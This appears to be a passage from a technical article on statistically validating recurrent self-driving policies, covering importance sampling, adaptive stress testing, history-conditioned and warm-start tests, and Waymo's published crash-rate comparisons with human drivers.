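Three numbers described each cut-in, but a recurrent policy may fail because of a long history, and the weight of a run is the product of its weights at each tick. Suppose a pedestrian is present and the team raises the miss rate from 0.4 to 0.5 at each of 200 ticks. The average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per tick, which compounds to about 2,550 over the crossing. By the usual measure of effective sample size, 2,550 such runs provide about as much information as one ordinary run. It is therefore better to change the probabilities of a few decisive events, such as whether a pedestrian is there and whether the obstruction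 lasts, and leave the rest at their natural rates.

Standard confidence intervals can be much too narrow when a few large importance weights dominate the estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees that hold for a finite number of samples.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way to make a policy fail. A search program chooses the disturbance $x_t$ at each tick, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's movement, and tries to solve

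$$\max_{x_1, \dots, x_T} \; \sum_{t} \ln p(x_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in a failure.}$$

The search usually uses reinforcement learning. The program receives $\ln p(x_t)$ as its reward at each tick and a large penalty if the run ends safely, though the penalty is smaller for a near miss. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes the general framework and applies it to aircraft collision avoidance.

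The method suits recurrent policies because it doesn't need access to their memory. If the search program controls every random event, the same disturbances from the same start always produce the same road state and the same network memory. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that the sequence of disturbances can therefore stand in for the simulator's hidden state. In their crosswalk scenario, the search exploited the car's failure to respond to pedestrians until they had stepped into the road. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, added an LSTM to the search program so that a single trained program could cover a continuous range of starting positions and speeds.

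For the leaky network (shrink factor 0.4) at the van, the search would return a pedestrian who produces a glimpse and then two blanks, because this sequence is more probable than three blanks. A developer could tell immediately from this result that the network had forgotten the glimpse.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In their simulation, a vehicle cut in front of the truck while noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They compared adaptive stress testing with random sampling and with a diffusion model, a generative network that they retrained repeatedly on the most dangerous noise found so far.

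| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| random sampling | 2,000 | 0 | not applicable |
| adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| diffusion model | 300 | about 3% | −1,491 |

Only the first row gives direct evidence of a failure rate, where 2,000 runs without a failure support an upper limit of 0.15% under the assumed noise. The 94.6% measures how well the search program had learned to cause collisions. The collisions it caused also resembled one another and required noise that was far less probable than the noise in the diffusion model's collisions. Warner and colleagues classed five of the diffusion model's nine collisions as planner failures and the other four as physically unavoidable.

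The noise caused a collision only when it shifted the other vehicle's apparent position to the left. The search scores each tick's error separately, so it treats a long run of errors in one direction as extremely improbable. A misaligned sensor could produce such a run on every trip, so a team should examine the failures the search finds even if the model ranks them as very unlikely.

### Testing histories instead of scenes

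*Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes Bench2Drive as the default closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving. The benchmark has 220 short routes, each built around one difficult scenario. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) explains that its designers chose short routes because long ones mix different kinds of failure. Short routes make failures easier to diagnose, but they leave little time for errors to develop in a recurrent policy's memory.

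POMDP theory suggests testing histories rather than single scenes, because the network's memory depends on the whole history, and the same scene can be safe after one history and dangerous after another. For example, when a pedestrian is behind the van and the latest reading is a blank, the leaky network stops if the earlier readings were two glimpses but drives on if they were a glimpse and a blank. These two histories would appear as one case in a list of tested scenes.

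Replaying recorded observations doesn't test how the policy's actions affect what it observes next. The history includes the car's actions, but in a replay the next observation depends on what the recorded driver did. If the policy brakes early at the van, the recording still shows the van approaching as it did for that driver. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for highway work zones, points out that replay also can't reveal a trade-off between progress and safety, because the recording fixes the car's progress.

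Replay scores can also favour the wrong qualities. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the version of a driving model trained in closed loop had a collision-free rate of 53.4% on replayed data, against 76.5% for the version trained on recordings. This may be because the closed-loop simulator executes only the first point of each planned path, while the replay test scores the whole path. Replay can still test perception, or compare two policies' actions on the same history, with few resources.

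The team should set hidden causes deliberately rather than leave them to chance. In 299 random crossings, only about 30 would have a pedestrian behind the van. If a collision is impossible when nobody is there, the team can put a pedestrian in every run and show that the collision probability in those runs is below 0.1, which takes 29 runs without a collision. On the street outside a school, where a pedestrian is present 30% of the time, the limit is 0.033 and the team needs 89 such runs. These tests can't establish the 10% or 30%, so the team must measure those separately. It should also stage obstructions that last for the whole crossing, which would reveal the latch's 40% collision rate in such cases.

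The contents of the policy's memory at the start of a test also affect the measured failure rate. The policy in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) reads the last five frames, and after a reset the software fills this buffer with copies of one frame. The policy's first input therefore shows no motion, and the copies take another fifth of a second to leave the buffer. In a recurrent policy, the effects of an artificial start could last much longer. A test that always starts with an empty memory also misses failures that build up over a long drive. If one crossing in fifty happens within a minute of a restart, one-minute tests reproduce the conditions of only 2% of crossings.

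Long runs help estimate failure rates only if they contain hazards. In an informal observation, the same CARLA policy drove for hours without a collision, but there was no other traffic. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) calls miles on empty roads "low value" for this reason.

### A procedure for warm starts and memory coverage

A team can combine these ideas as follows.

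1. Let the policy drive in varied simulated traffic before each test. Draw the length of this warm-up from real trip lengths, and include restarts as often as they occur in service.
2. Save a snapshot of the simulator, the network memory and everything else the car's software carries forward. The road state and the memory must come from the same drive, because a memory vector copied into another scene may form a combination that never occurs.
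3. Bring the van into view and set the hidden causes, such as the pedestrian and a lasting obstruction. Then run the policy in closed loop until the crossing ends, and weight the results by how common each cause is.
4. Run several continuations from each snapshot if this saves time, but don't count them as independent. With 50 snapshots, 20 continuations each and a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes from the same snapshot, the 1,000 runs are worth about 208.
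5. Add some very long drives, with vans spread over several hours, and check whether failures become more frequent with time since the last restart.
6. Sort the memory vectors from the snapshots into groups, by clustering or by the nodes of an extracted controller, and record which groups the tests have covered with and without a pedestrian.

The last step allows a rough estimate of what the tests have missed. If the snapshots are independent, the share of crossings that start in a group not yet seen is about the number of groups seen exactly once divided by the number of snapshots (the Good-Turing estimate). With 10,000 snapshots and 120 groups seen once, about 1.2% of crossings would start in an untested group. A policy that failed in all of those crossings would exceed the failure limit of 0.01 even if it had passed every test.

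A low figure is less informative, because two memories in the same group can still lead to different actions. Adaptive stress testing can help by starting from snapshots in rarely seen groups and searching for failures.

Closed-loop simulation, binomial bounds, importance sampling and stress testing are established methods, but branching from the middle of a run is newer. *BranchDrive* (2026) tries several actions from one decision point while keeping the route and random seed fixed. A memory test would instead keep the past fixed and vary what is hidden. The usual benchmark protocols do not include warm starts with the full memory, tests conditioned on hidden causes or counts of memory groups, all of which follow from the product chain. There is no accepted rule for how finely to divide the memory.

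### Waymo's record on the road

Driving on real roads avoids the simulator's errors. Waymo publishes crash data for 271.3 million miles driven through June 2026 without a human driver, and compares the data with human driving in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
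| serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the US road safety regulator, regardless of who was at fault. The human rates come from police reports and mileage data for the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. The method follows the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues.

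An independent study supports the general result. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's service has caused far less harm than average human driving on the same streets. The evidence concerns the whole system, including the sensors, maps, driving models, onboard validation layer and remote staff, and it also reflects the choice of where to operate. A network that forgets pedestrians could have the same crash record if another part of the system corrected its errors.

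The comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo considers its freeway mileage too small to analyse. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune) that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Six days earlier, three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier pause and corrective changes, but cars kept entering construction zones afterwards.

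Waymo says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not have changed its injury rate even if the comparison had included freeways. Sataua's report gives no technical cause, so the incidents aren't evidence of a memory fault. But they illustrate why failures in a fleet may not be independent, because many cars run the same software and can make the same mistake on the same day.

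### From a fleet's record to a new policy

Each software update changes the policy, which changes the histories that occur and what the memory holds. *Certified Control* (2021) calls the evidence from past miles invalid once the code changes. That is too strict if an update is small and other tests show that it leaves the relevant behaviour unchanged, but the old mileage alone can't show this. Waymo pools data across releases to have enough for a comparison with human drivers, and uses a separate safety case to decide whether a new release is ready.

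The mileage needed to test a new release depends on the claim. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected at the human rate. A new release would have to drive about 8.7 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower than the human rate. It would have to drive about 116 million miles without one to show that its rate is no worse than Waymo's past average, and Waymo would probably have changed the software again by then.

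Deaths are rarer still, and *Certified Control* cites a requirement of 275 million miles without a death to show a lower fatality rate than human drivers, who have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Waymo's total mileage is just short of this even with all releases combined, and the company does not yet report fatal crashes separately. The requirement also depends on the statistical method. In an example with 43 deaths in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), a conservative Bayesian analysis needed 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods.

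Crash reductions measured in current operating areas also may not hold in new ones. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, and from 48% for front-to-rear crashes to 97% for single-vehicle crashes. A city with a different mix of traffic could therefore have a different average reduction even if the software behaved identically. None of the cities in the data has much snow, so the data provide no evidence about driving in snow.

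Some fleet measurements remain useful after a policy update because they depend mainly on the street. Examples are the share of parked vans with a pedestrian behind them and how long an obstruction typically lasts. A team can use these measurements to set the probabilities in its simulator and to weight its staged tests, then repeat the closed-loop runs for each new policy without collecting the road data again.
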